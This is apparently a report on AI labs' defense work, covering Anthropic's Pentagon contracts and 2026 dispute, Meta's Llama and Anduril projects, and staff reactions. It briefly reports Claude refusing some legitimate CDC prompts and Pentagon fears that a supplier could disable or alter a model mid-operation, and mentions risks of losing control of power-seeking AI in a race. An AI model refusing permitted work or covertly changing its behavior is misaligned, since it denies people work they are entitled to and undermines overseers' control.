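### Custom models and the Pentagon award

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had made exclusively for US government customers, particularly those handling classified information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. Anthropic expected the models to help with intelligence analysis, threat assessment, "operational support" and strategic planning. The Pentagon award followed in July and also involved further training of Anthropic's models.

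Hubinger's endorsement was about intelligence analysis and doesn't automatically extend to this work. Supporting an operation is closer to the uses that Hubinger thought would need careful consideration. An employee could consistently have approved of the 2024 partnership and opposed the 2025 work. The commenter who worried about adversarial training also had a stronger case once Anthropic was building custom models, although training a model to summarize secret reports doesn't necessarily teach it anything about killing people.

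No staff petition or resignation over Claude Gov or the 2025 award is widely known. This is weak evidence that staff approved, especially since few employees would have known what agencies did with the models.

### Why so few employees spoke up

If Hubinger is right, Anthropic told its staff about the deal before it told the public, which probably prevented some anger. Many Google employees had learned of Maven late, and some at OpenAI had read in the press that their company had dropped its military ban. But Hubinger didn't describe a vote, or any change to the terms that Anthropic employees had won, so those who disliked the deal may have had earlier notice but no say in it.

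Anthropic's hiring may matter more. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes its founders as safety-minded refugees from OpenAI, and many people joined because they trusted those founders to handle dangerous technology, while people who didn't had reasons to stay away. One comment in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread by a critic of the company, advised readers to work on alignment at Anthropic "if you must" but not to help make its models more capable. The partnership also didn't break a ban on military customers, because Anthropic had none.

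But people who choose an employer for its work on catastrophic risk can hold any view of the US military. They are more likely to trust management, but they may not support a given contract. Some employees probably agreed with Hubinger, and others may have considered defense work acceptable in exchange for influence over AI policy. Without a survey, it is impossible to tell how many held either view.

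Employees who objected had several reasons not to do so on a public forum. Hubinger invited suggestions about what Anthropic should do differently, but warned that they would probably go unanswered, to avoid revealing anything private. One response urged the company not to ask employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticize an employer, sometimes even after they leave. Fowler eventually accepted that answers were a lot to ask of Hubinger if Anthropic had to review each one.

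Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported "internal disquiet" among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon. The unease may have started with that winter's dispute over AI safeguards, or some engineers may have felt it since the Palantir deal but told only their colleagues.

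## National security arguments inside the AI safety community

Hubinger defended the Palantir deal by arguing that people worried about catastrophe have to engage with the US government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already published a longer version of this argument in June 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published another that October.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

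Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He expected superintelligence to follow AGI soon, because AGI could do AI research and so build its own successors. He called this process an intelligence explosion.

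In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He compared this advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thought that with billions of automated scientists designing weapons, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive, and would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He believed China could still compete because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal the labs' research.

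Aschenbrenner argued that a large American lead would make AI development safer. He thought developers might need to stop for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems. A country that was two years ahead could do this, but one that was only two months ahead probably wouldn't risk it. On this view, even someone who cares only about preventing accidents should want the United States to be well ahead. Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race was close, because either side could gain so much by cheating. He proposed offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. He concluded that American labs had a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

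In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also preferred it to private control of superintelligence. He thought that a chief executive with a private superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders had a much longer record than any lab's governance structure.

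### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about how AI could improve health and prosperity, but one section deals with war and government. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself. His "current guess" at a solution was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, its remaining rivals would be better off giving up the competition than continuing it. Amodei wrote that this would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir the month after the essay was published.

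Amodei's second essay on the subject, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on January 26, 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In this one he wrote much more about what democracies might do with AI themselves. He ranked the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize or hold power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, followed by other countries with large data centers and then AI companies. He still wanted to arm democracies, but "within limits", and argued that they should use AI for national defense except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

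Amodei considered domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He found it harder to draw a line on fully autonomous weapons and on AI that plans strategy, because both could help defend a democracy.

Soon afterward, Anthropic defended slightly different limits against the Pentagon, on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In its public statement on the dispute, it objected to such weapons mainly because current models weren't reliable enough and proper oversight didn't yet exist. It had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. An employee who thinks it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill someone would have found support in this position only for as long as those problems lasted.

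### The argument in four premises

The case for defense work that emerges from these essays, and from defenders such as Hubinger, has four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, probably soon, whatever any one lab does.
2. It matters a great deal which states lead, because a dictatorship with the best AI could dominate other countries and become almost impossible to overthrow.
3. Democratic governments will get AI for their militaries with or without a given lab.
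4. A lab that works with the government gains some influence over how safely it uses AI.

If all four premises are true, a lab that worries about catastrophe has good reason to do some defense work, but the premises don't show which contracts it should sign. The fourth premise is the least developed in the essays, although it probably matters most to someone who works on safety at a lab.

### Whether racing makes catastrophe more likely

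Amodei called the idea of stopping AI development, or slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. Many critics accept that one company can't stop AI by quitting but reject the race that Amodei and Aschenbrenner recommend. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests.

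Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons to avoid a race. The United States might lose it. It could also lead to war, partly because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. And developers in a hurry could lose control of AI. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could start the race. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on AI safety, *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the same criticism of *Situational Awareness*, arguing that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps to turn it into one.

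*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses Aschenbrenner's own assumptions to argue against him, claiming that the features that would make superintelligence valuable would also make it dangerous to pursue. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, a rival that understood this would have reason to attack before the leader got there. The leader could avoid this danger if the rival didn't understand the stakes, or if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large. A rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the leader couldn't count on winning. The paper adds that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is, in theory, highest.

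Aschenbrenner agreed that a close race would be terrible, which is why he wanted a large lead. Amodei similarly wanted to deny China chips for a few years and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. This answers much of the objection, provided the leader slows down. But Amodei also described AI as such a "glittering prize" that civilization would find it very hard to restrain, and it isn't obvious why a government or company in the lead would behave differently.

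The objection to racing applies more strongly to building frontier models than to selling finished ones to intelligence analysts. Defense contracts may make a race worse by bringing in money and persuading Beijing that American AI is a military program, but most of the acceleration comes from the labs' ordinary work. Someone fully convinced by Rendall and colleagues would probably refuse to work at a lab, rather than stay and oppose its Pentagon contract. Tegmark has described people in AI safety as increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely". The labs presumably employ far more people from that camp than from the other.

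### Whether military AI could help someone seize power

Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both fear that AI would remove this limit on a dictator. It could do the same in a democracy. Amodei worried that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that if an AI were strong enough to give a country a decisive advantage, democratic checks probably could not contain the power of whoever controlled it. A lab that arms a democracy against foreign dictators might therefore help someone inside that democracy become a dictator.

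Aschenbrenner replied that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that American institutions have long prevented this. That is a fair point about today's army, but one safeguard he named, generals who refuse illegal orders, protects people less as machines replace the soldiers under those generals.

He also wrote in a footnote that a lab's chief executive who used superintelligence to stage a coup wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. If so, staff would also lose most of their leverage over military contracts. In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Amodei cautioned that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Staff therefore still had some leverage, but those who plan to object later may have less.

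Amodei responded to the danger of a coup by setting limits on what governments may do with AI. Scott Alexander, whose blog many people in AI safety read, supported Anthropic's limits in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* but wasn't sure what would stop the Pentagon from agreeing to them and then breaking them. He thought Anthropic could refuse to cooperate, and that the secrecy that makes it hard to sue over classified work would then hamper the Pentagon too. Anthropic would have to find out about the breach before it could respond this way.

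### The cost to people outside the United States

Amodei and Aschenbrenner write about an alliance of democracies, but the contracts are mostly with the US government. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Anthropic's statement, a non-American reader pointed out that the company had objected only to mass surveillance inside the United States, and asked whether it thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. In the statement, Anthropic supported "lawful foreign intelligence", and US law gives foreigners abroad much less protection than it gives Americans.

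Another reader also opposed mass surveillance of anyone but complained that Anthropic's critics often ignored the hard tradeoffs it faced. The complaint is partly right, since every democracy spies abroad and an intelligence agency would probably reject a supplier that forbade it. But if a lab allows such spying, some of the harm would fall on people in other countries, who have no vote in the decision. Some of them work for the labs. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London.

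The magazine Current Affairs criticized the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It said Amodei wanted to supply the military of a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Amodei had acknowledged that safeguards were eroding in some democracies. Someone can believe both that Chinese dominance would be worse and that the US military often does wrong. But that person has reason to judge each contract separately, and to approve fewer than the talk of defending democracy might suggest.

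### Whether governments would get AI anyway

Leicht, in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, doubted that Washington would respond decisively when it mattered. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argued that a secret national project makes sense only if it protects some step that China couldn't easily reproduce, and that some of the software built around AI models is so cheap and simple that China could easily reproduce it.

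The argument for defense work requires only that the Pentagon have other suppliers, which is a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner's prediction. By 2026 it did, and Alexander advised the department to replace Anthropic with OpenAI or Google if it disliked Anthropic's terms. The premise was weaker in 2024, when the Pentagon had fewer labs to choose from and a refusal by the best ones might have caused some delay. Each lab that accepted military work then made it easier for the next one to say that its own refusal would achieve nothing.

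### What engagement had bought

By January 2026, Anthropic had been supplying intelligence agencies for well over a year. In his essay that month, Amodei wrote that US policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures his company favored (export controls on chips and judicious regulation). Later that year, he wrote that such measures were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. Defense work may have improved Anthropic's access to officials, but by his account it hadn't changed policy much.

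Anthropic had more influence over its own product. Its contracts with the Pentagon included its two red lines, which the company said hadn't slowed the military's use of Claude. A lab with no contract couldn't have set such terms. But this influence lasted only while the Pentagon accepted them. The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic remove the red lines and threatened the company when it refused.

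### Whether the argument is just good for business

This argument favors building AI and selling it to the government, as people who own shares in AI companies have probably noticed. Quartz described Amodei as giving his 2026 warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund focused on AGI alongside his essays. According to The Decoder, critics of Amodei's essay brought up Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon award and its partnership with Palantir.

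Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and Amodei wrote that he and his co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He also told people who had urged him to keep quiet that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year of public disagreements with the administration. That rise also shows that speaking out hadn't yet cost investors much. Anthropic stood to lose far more from the threats of 2026, and it kept its limits.

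None of this makes the premises true or false. But a financial interest is a good reason to give more weight to people who have studied the question and own no shares, and many of them reject the conclusion.

### How the 2026 dispute divided people who shared the premises

Even if Aschenbrenner and Amodei agreed on every premise, they could give different advice to a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner thought it obvious that elected governments should control the most powerful weapons, and wanted the government in charge of superintelligence "regardless of the Administration". That suggests letting the Pentagon decide how to use the technology, although he also wanted Congress and the usual checks involved. Amodei thought democracies needed limits too, which suggests refusing some of their demands.

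Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, started from Amodei's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI is that powerful, a company that builds it is creating a rival to the US military, and no government will allow this. In his view, Anthropic could either accept a subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

The best-known reply from within AI safety came from Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which gives people career advice and encourages many of them to work on AI risk. Wiblin (2026) addressed Thompson's criticism and two others in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*

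The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge of hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who had called for more government oversight for years, answered that wanting safety rules for AI doesn't commit anyone to supporting whatever a government does with its power. He compared this to letting a fire chief close streets for public safety but objecting if the chief began demanding bribes to reopen them. This refutes Andreessen's version of the charge, but there is still some tension between saying that companies shouldn't decide alone how to use AI and cheering when one of them sets the terms. Wiblin accepted that the best process can sometimes produce a bad result, and he thought people should weigh process and result in each case.

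Wiblin argued in response to Thompson that predicting an abuse of power doesn't justify it. He also doubted that the Pentagon had acted out of fear of a private superweapon. A government with that fear would presumably regulate the whole industry, ask Congress for new laws and try to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, the lab that had done the most to work with the government and warn it of this danger. This is a strong argument about the Pentagon's motives, but it does less to show that Anthropic was prudent, since a government can ruin a company for petty reasons as easily as for serious ones. Wiblin answered that Anthropic had a good chance in court and that a victory would protect the rest of the industry.

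Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argued that even a rule as plain as not targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that elected leaders should make those decisions, not executives. Wiblin thought this was a legitimate worry and a potentially reasonable ground for the Pentagon to end Anthropic's contract and find another supplier. But he thought a democracy also has to let people refuse work they think is wrong without being crushed for it. He added that the contract didn't let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly, and that the Pentagon had since accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI.

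Wiblin also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use as said the military should use AI however it wants. The poll shows that Anthropic's position was popular, but Luckey's question was who should have authority to set the rules, and a majority can be wrong about that or change its mind.

Few people in AI safety seem to have sided with the Pentagon. One reader who replied to Wiblin knew of nobody in the community who had, and worried that many were becoming "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" because its opponent had behaved so badly. Alexander was enthusiastic, though he wouldn't have chosen this issue for a fight and was mainly encouraged that Anthropic would put some principle ahead of profit. Going by these reactions, the dispute divided the AI safety community from others who expect AI to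 be enormously powerful, such as Thompson, while people inside the community disagreed mostly about how far to trust Anthropic.

### Whom the ideas moved

Leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI used these arguments. Amodei's statement during the dispute began with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and OpenAI's executives had told staff much the same in December 2024. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic's founders had seen the national security implications of AI before they left OpenAI. If he remembered correctly, they held this belief years before the contracts, but he was speaking as the head of a company that already had defense customers.

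The essays came too late to explain the first changes. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, five months before Aschenbrenner's essay and nine months before Amodei's. People at OpenAI could have learned of similar ideas earlier, though. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner popularized the idea.

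Much less is known about employees. Aschenbrenner wrote that the idea of a government project surprised his friends in San Francisco, but that most found it obvious once they had considered it. His friends are a poor sample, and agreeing with a forecast is different from offering to help the Pentagon. Amodei thanked "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for comments on drafts of his 2026 essay, so many of them had read the argument before it was published. It may have persuaded some of them, and others may have pressed him to add the limits.

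Hubinger is a clearer case because he defended engagement under his own name, but he didn't credit either essay with changing his mind. The OpenAI employees who replied to their executives that the United States also arms authoritarian allies had evidently understood the argument about democracies but weren't convinced by it.

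## Meta opens Llama to defense agencies, 2024–2026

Meta also argued that democracies should lead in AI, but anyone could download its Llama models. On Friday, November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers working for China's military had built a military tool on Llama. The following Monday, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defense agencies and their contractors.

### The Chinese military's use of Llama

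Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a reprint of the Reuters story, describes a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which were part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers had further trained a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters to process intelligence and help with operational decisions, and called the result ChatBIT. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese aviation company with military ties described using Llama 2 to develop ways of jamming enemy electronics from the air.

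ChatBIT may not have been very useful. Reuters couldn't confirm its capabilities, and the researchers had trained it on only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most such models. The comparison was a little unfair, since adapting an existing model takes far less data than training one from scratch.

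Meta said, correctly, that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated its policy. But the license was more likely to restrain an American contractor with a legal department than a Chinese military laboratory.

### An exception to a ban that stayed in place

Meta never deleted its ban on military use. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the models that were current in late 2024, repeats the military clause from Llama 2's policy. The clause is part of a wider rule against activities that risk death or injury. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for models released in 2025, has the same clause and adds references to US law on biological and chemical weapons.

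In November 2024, Meta made an exception for chosen users. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) without mentioning the clause. He named 14 companies that would help bring Llama to government agencies, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. According to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald, Meta would also share the models with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

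Other agencies and government partners can ask for permission by email, and Meta decides case by case, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Two companies that download the same file can therefore have different rights to use it.

Clegg's examples ranged from helping technicians diagnose aircraft faults to helping national security teams plan operations. He wrote that countries should use AI ethically and in line with international law. But he didn't list any military use that Meta would still refuse, so employees couldn't tell from the announcement whether Meta would permit a tool for choosing bombing targets.

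Meta was probably planning the exception before the Reuters story, since it could hardly have arranged 14 partnerships over a weekend. Clegg wrote that Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its software. The story probably affected how Meta presented the decision, and perhaps when. Two people with knowledge of the company told the Times that executives worried about harsh regulation of open-source AI, and the Times reported that the Reuters story had heightened those fears. Meta could point to American defense customers to answer the charge that its openness mainly helped China.

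Clegg argued that the world would settle on some open-source standard for AI whether or not the United States took part, so it was better for the standard to be American than Chinese. Amodei's argument depends instead on keeping key technology away from adversaries. An employee persuaded by Amodei could have welcomed the Pentagon as a user and still objected to publishing the models. Someone who had joined Meta because it published its models might have objected only to the Pentagon using them.

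### Why staff had little to withhold

Scale AI's Defense Llama shows how little Meta's employees had to do with the military work. Scale advertised the chatbot with a picture of it recommending guided bombs to destroy a concrete building while limiting collateral damage. Munitions experts told The Intercept (2024) that the advice was useless. One of them, former Army bomb disposal technician Trevor Ball, said it included a type of bomb the United States doesn't have. Scale replied that the picture wasn't meant to represent the real product, and added a caption saying it was for demonstration only. Meta declined to comment.

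Scale had customized Llama to make Defense Llama and was marketing it, so no Meta engineer needed to be involved. Google employees, by contrast, could refuse to work on Maven in 2018 because the company was still supplying the software and help. Users had downloaded Meta's models more than 350 million times by August 2024, and Defense Llama would have kept working even if everyone on the Llama team had resigned the day after Clegg's announcement.

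The staff still had some leverage. They could have pressed Meta to withdraw its permission, and a large contractor would probably have complied rather than risk a lawsuit. They could also have refused to build the next model, which would have mattered because AI models go out of date quickly. But Llama is a general product with a huge number of civilian users, so persuading colleagues to stop working on it is much harder than persuading them to leave a project that exists only for the military.

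The military may still have been using Llama in May 2026, even though Meta was absent from the Pentagon's classified-network agreements that month. Senator Warren's office listed eight companies as parties to the agreements, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which Clegg had named as Llama partners. Any of the three could presumably put Llama on a classified network without Meta signing an agreement.

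Employees might have more say over Meta's newer models. By 2026 the company's developer site listed a model family called Muse and a service for using Meta's models over the internet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, so if the military used Muse through that service, staff could demand that Meta end its access.

### The headset for soldiers

Meta's partnership with Anduril involved much more than letting the military use Llama. In May 2025 the two companies announced that they would design and build headsets and related devices for the US military. According to the announcement, ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), the devices would improve soldiers' perception and let them control autonomous machines on the battlefield. The companies said they had funded the work with private capital and that it would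 save the military billions of dollars by using technology built for consumers.

The first system, EagleEye, would help soldiers detect distant drones and find hidden targets, according to WSJ's *Meta Fired Palmer Luckey. Now, They're Teaming Up on a Defense Contract*. Soldiers would also use it to operate AI-powered weapons. The devices were to run on Meta's AI models and Anduril's autonomy software. The project is hard to describe as merely defensive, or as a third party's use of a model Meta had published.

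Meta and Anduril also submitted a joint proposal for the Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program, as UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets* reported. The program replaced an earlier one, originally led by Microsoft and worth up to $22 billion, whose headsets made some soldiers nauseous. The Army gave prototype contracts to Anduril and two competitors, Rivet and Elbit Systems of America.

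The project was still in testing in August 2026. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reported that Army Rangers had tried Anduril's first headsets and that the company would deliver 170 redesigned prototypes for tests starting in early 2027. Anduril had worked with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley on the glasses. An Anduril executive said the Army might choose a winner and award a production contract in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

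Meta employees had more work they could refuse to do on the headset than on Llama. Anduril would need Meta's continued help if Meta's parts required changes, and the Army hadn't yet committed to buying the system in large numbers. The headset is the closest to Project Maven of Meta's known defense work.

### What staff are known to have said

There is no widely known petition, open letter, resignation or leaked internal post by Meta employees about the Llama exception or the headset. In its story on the exception, the Times mentioned loud past protests over military deals at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but none at Meta.

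The best-known comments came from management. In June 2025, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told a conference that "the tides have turned" in Silicon Valley. Slashdot's *Meta's Push Into Defense Tech Reflects Cultural Shift, CTO Says* quotes him as saying that a "silent majority" had long wanted to pursue defense projects. Bosworth also became a lieutenant colonel in an Army unit called Detachment 201, according to San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*.

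Bosworth may be right about what the majority wants, but its silence is poor evidence, because employees who dislike defense work but think complaining is pointless also stay silent. He was also talking about Silicon Valley in general, so his remark doesn't measure opinion at Meta.

Fortune (2025) recalled that Meta, then called Facebook, had fired Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, eight years earlier, after his donation to a pro-Trump group caused an uproar among employees. When the partnership was announced, Luckey and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posed together smiling. No second uproar is known, which suggests that something had changed, though the first was about a political donation and is weak evidence of what employees thought of weapons.

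### Explaining the quiet

Since 2022 Meta has told staff to keep some divisive subjects, such as abortion, off internal channels. Rules like this probably make people more careful about posting anything political, although it isn't clear that they would cover a complaint about Meta's own defense work.

They did not prevent a protest in January 2025, two months after the Llama announcement. Meta had changed its moderation rules to let users call LGBTQ+ people mentally ill, and employees objected angrily on the company's internal platform. One posted that they were "LGBT and Mentally Ill" and would take time out. 404 Media's *‘It’s Total Chaos Internally at Meta Right Now’* drew on internal conversations and interviews with five current employees, so people were willing to leak as well as post. This also counts against fear of job loss as a full explanation, even after several years of layoffs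 across the industry. Both pressures applied to critics of the moderation rules as much as to critics of defense work. They may still have had some effect, because an employee might take a risk over a personal insult that they wouldn't take over a contractor's chatbot.

Staff also had other things to be angry about. Meta introduced a tool that records employees' mouse movements and clicks to train AI agents, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The Pragmatic Engineer described core engineers who felt badly treated as the company pushed them to use AI constantly. Both disputes affected employees' daily work, unlike the Army headset.

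The timing only partly fits this explanation. Meta announced the Llama exception the day before a US presidential election, when many employees were probably preoccupied with the vote. But the moderation dispute came two months later, and the recording tool arrived after the Anduril announcement, so neither can explain why staff were quiet at first. Other grievances also don't always distract people from a military contract. At Google in 2018, they helped persuade some of the objectors to resign.

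The models' openness better explains why staff were quiet about Llama. People who worked on it already knew that strangers would use it in ways they couldn't control, and after the Reuters story they knew these included Chinese military researchers. Keeping the ban for American agencies could easily have seemed pointless, even to someone who disliked the Pentagon. Meta's policy change, like OpenAI's earlier that year, also involved no single contract to cancel.

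None of this applies to the headset, which Meta was helping to design for one military customer. Employees may have approved of it, or seen it as equipment that would keep soldiers safe. Most of them work on social media and advertising, and many may not have thought much about it. Public evidence doesn't strongly support any of these explanations.

The organizers of the main open letter supporting Anthropic in 2026 invited only Google and OpenAI employees to sign, so the absence of Meta employees doesn't help answer the question.

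## Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon and its own staff

The dispute behind that letter began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Much of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the undisputed facts set out in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

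By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon didn't treat the policy's remaining limits as a security problem at the time. It granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while those limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

### From emails to an ultimatum

Between December 4 and March 4, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's training and testing hadn't shown Claude to be safe for autonomous warfare, which it couldn't yet carry out reliably, or for domestic surveillance, in which it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. On January 15 he told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing"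 how the military runs its operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On January 9 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract it uses to buy AI services. The order appeared in a memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Michael kept trading drafts with Amodei, but he was now negotiating over a term his boss had made mandatory.

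The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the forces had used Claude during the operation. After the operation, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked someone at Palantir about it. A senior official told Axios that the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot in the raid. Anthropic denied this.

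It is unclear from the court record what the executive meant. The executive may have been asking whether the raid was right, whether it was legal, or whether Claude was capable of the task. But the government doesn't dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use, before the Pentagon took any action against the company.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's account, which the government didn't contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

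If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would use the act to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs.

### The Pentagon's case

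The Pentagon's main argument, like Palmer Luckey's, was about authority. The department argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may legally do, so a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Hegseth told Amodei that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post quoted by Zeale that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

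If that is true, the two limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon, which raises the question of why it fought so hard to remove them. Officials said the limits were vague and could interfere with other work. One told Axios that there was a large gray area around both, and that the department couldn't negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block one. Another official, quoted in *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires*, said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

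As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, and an offer to grant exceptions seems more accommodating than a flat ban. Still, if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was a bad one for air defense, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

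The government also worried about refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests malice or negligence. The incident showed that a safeguard designed for the public can stop a government scientist from doing legitimate work. Lawfare describes a related government concern that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its own view of morality.

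The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic made the dispute more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael said on a podcast that the question about the Maduro raid had made him imagine a refusal during the next raid. He raised this with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they relied on one provider with no alternative. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that the other labs were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

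These are good reasons for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but they don't show that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, which is closer to what the designation required. The law Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael therefore argued in a four-page memorandum that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. His evidence of hostility was mostly Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations, including what it had told the press.

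### Anthropic refuses

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do what the Pentagon asked. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy.

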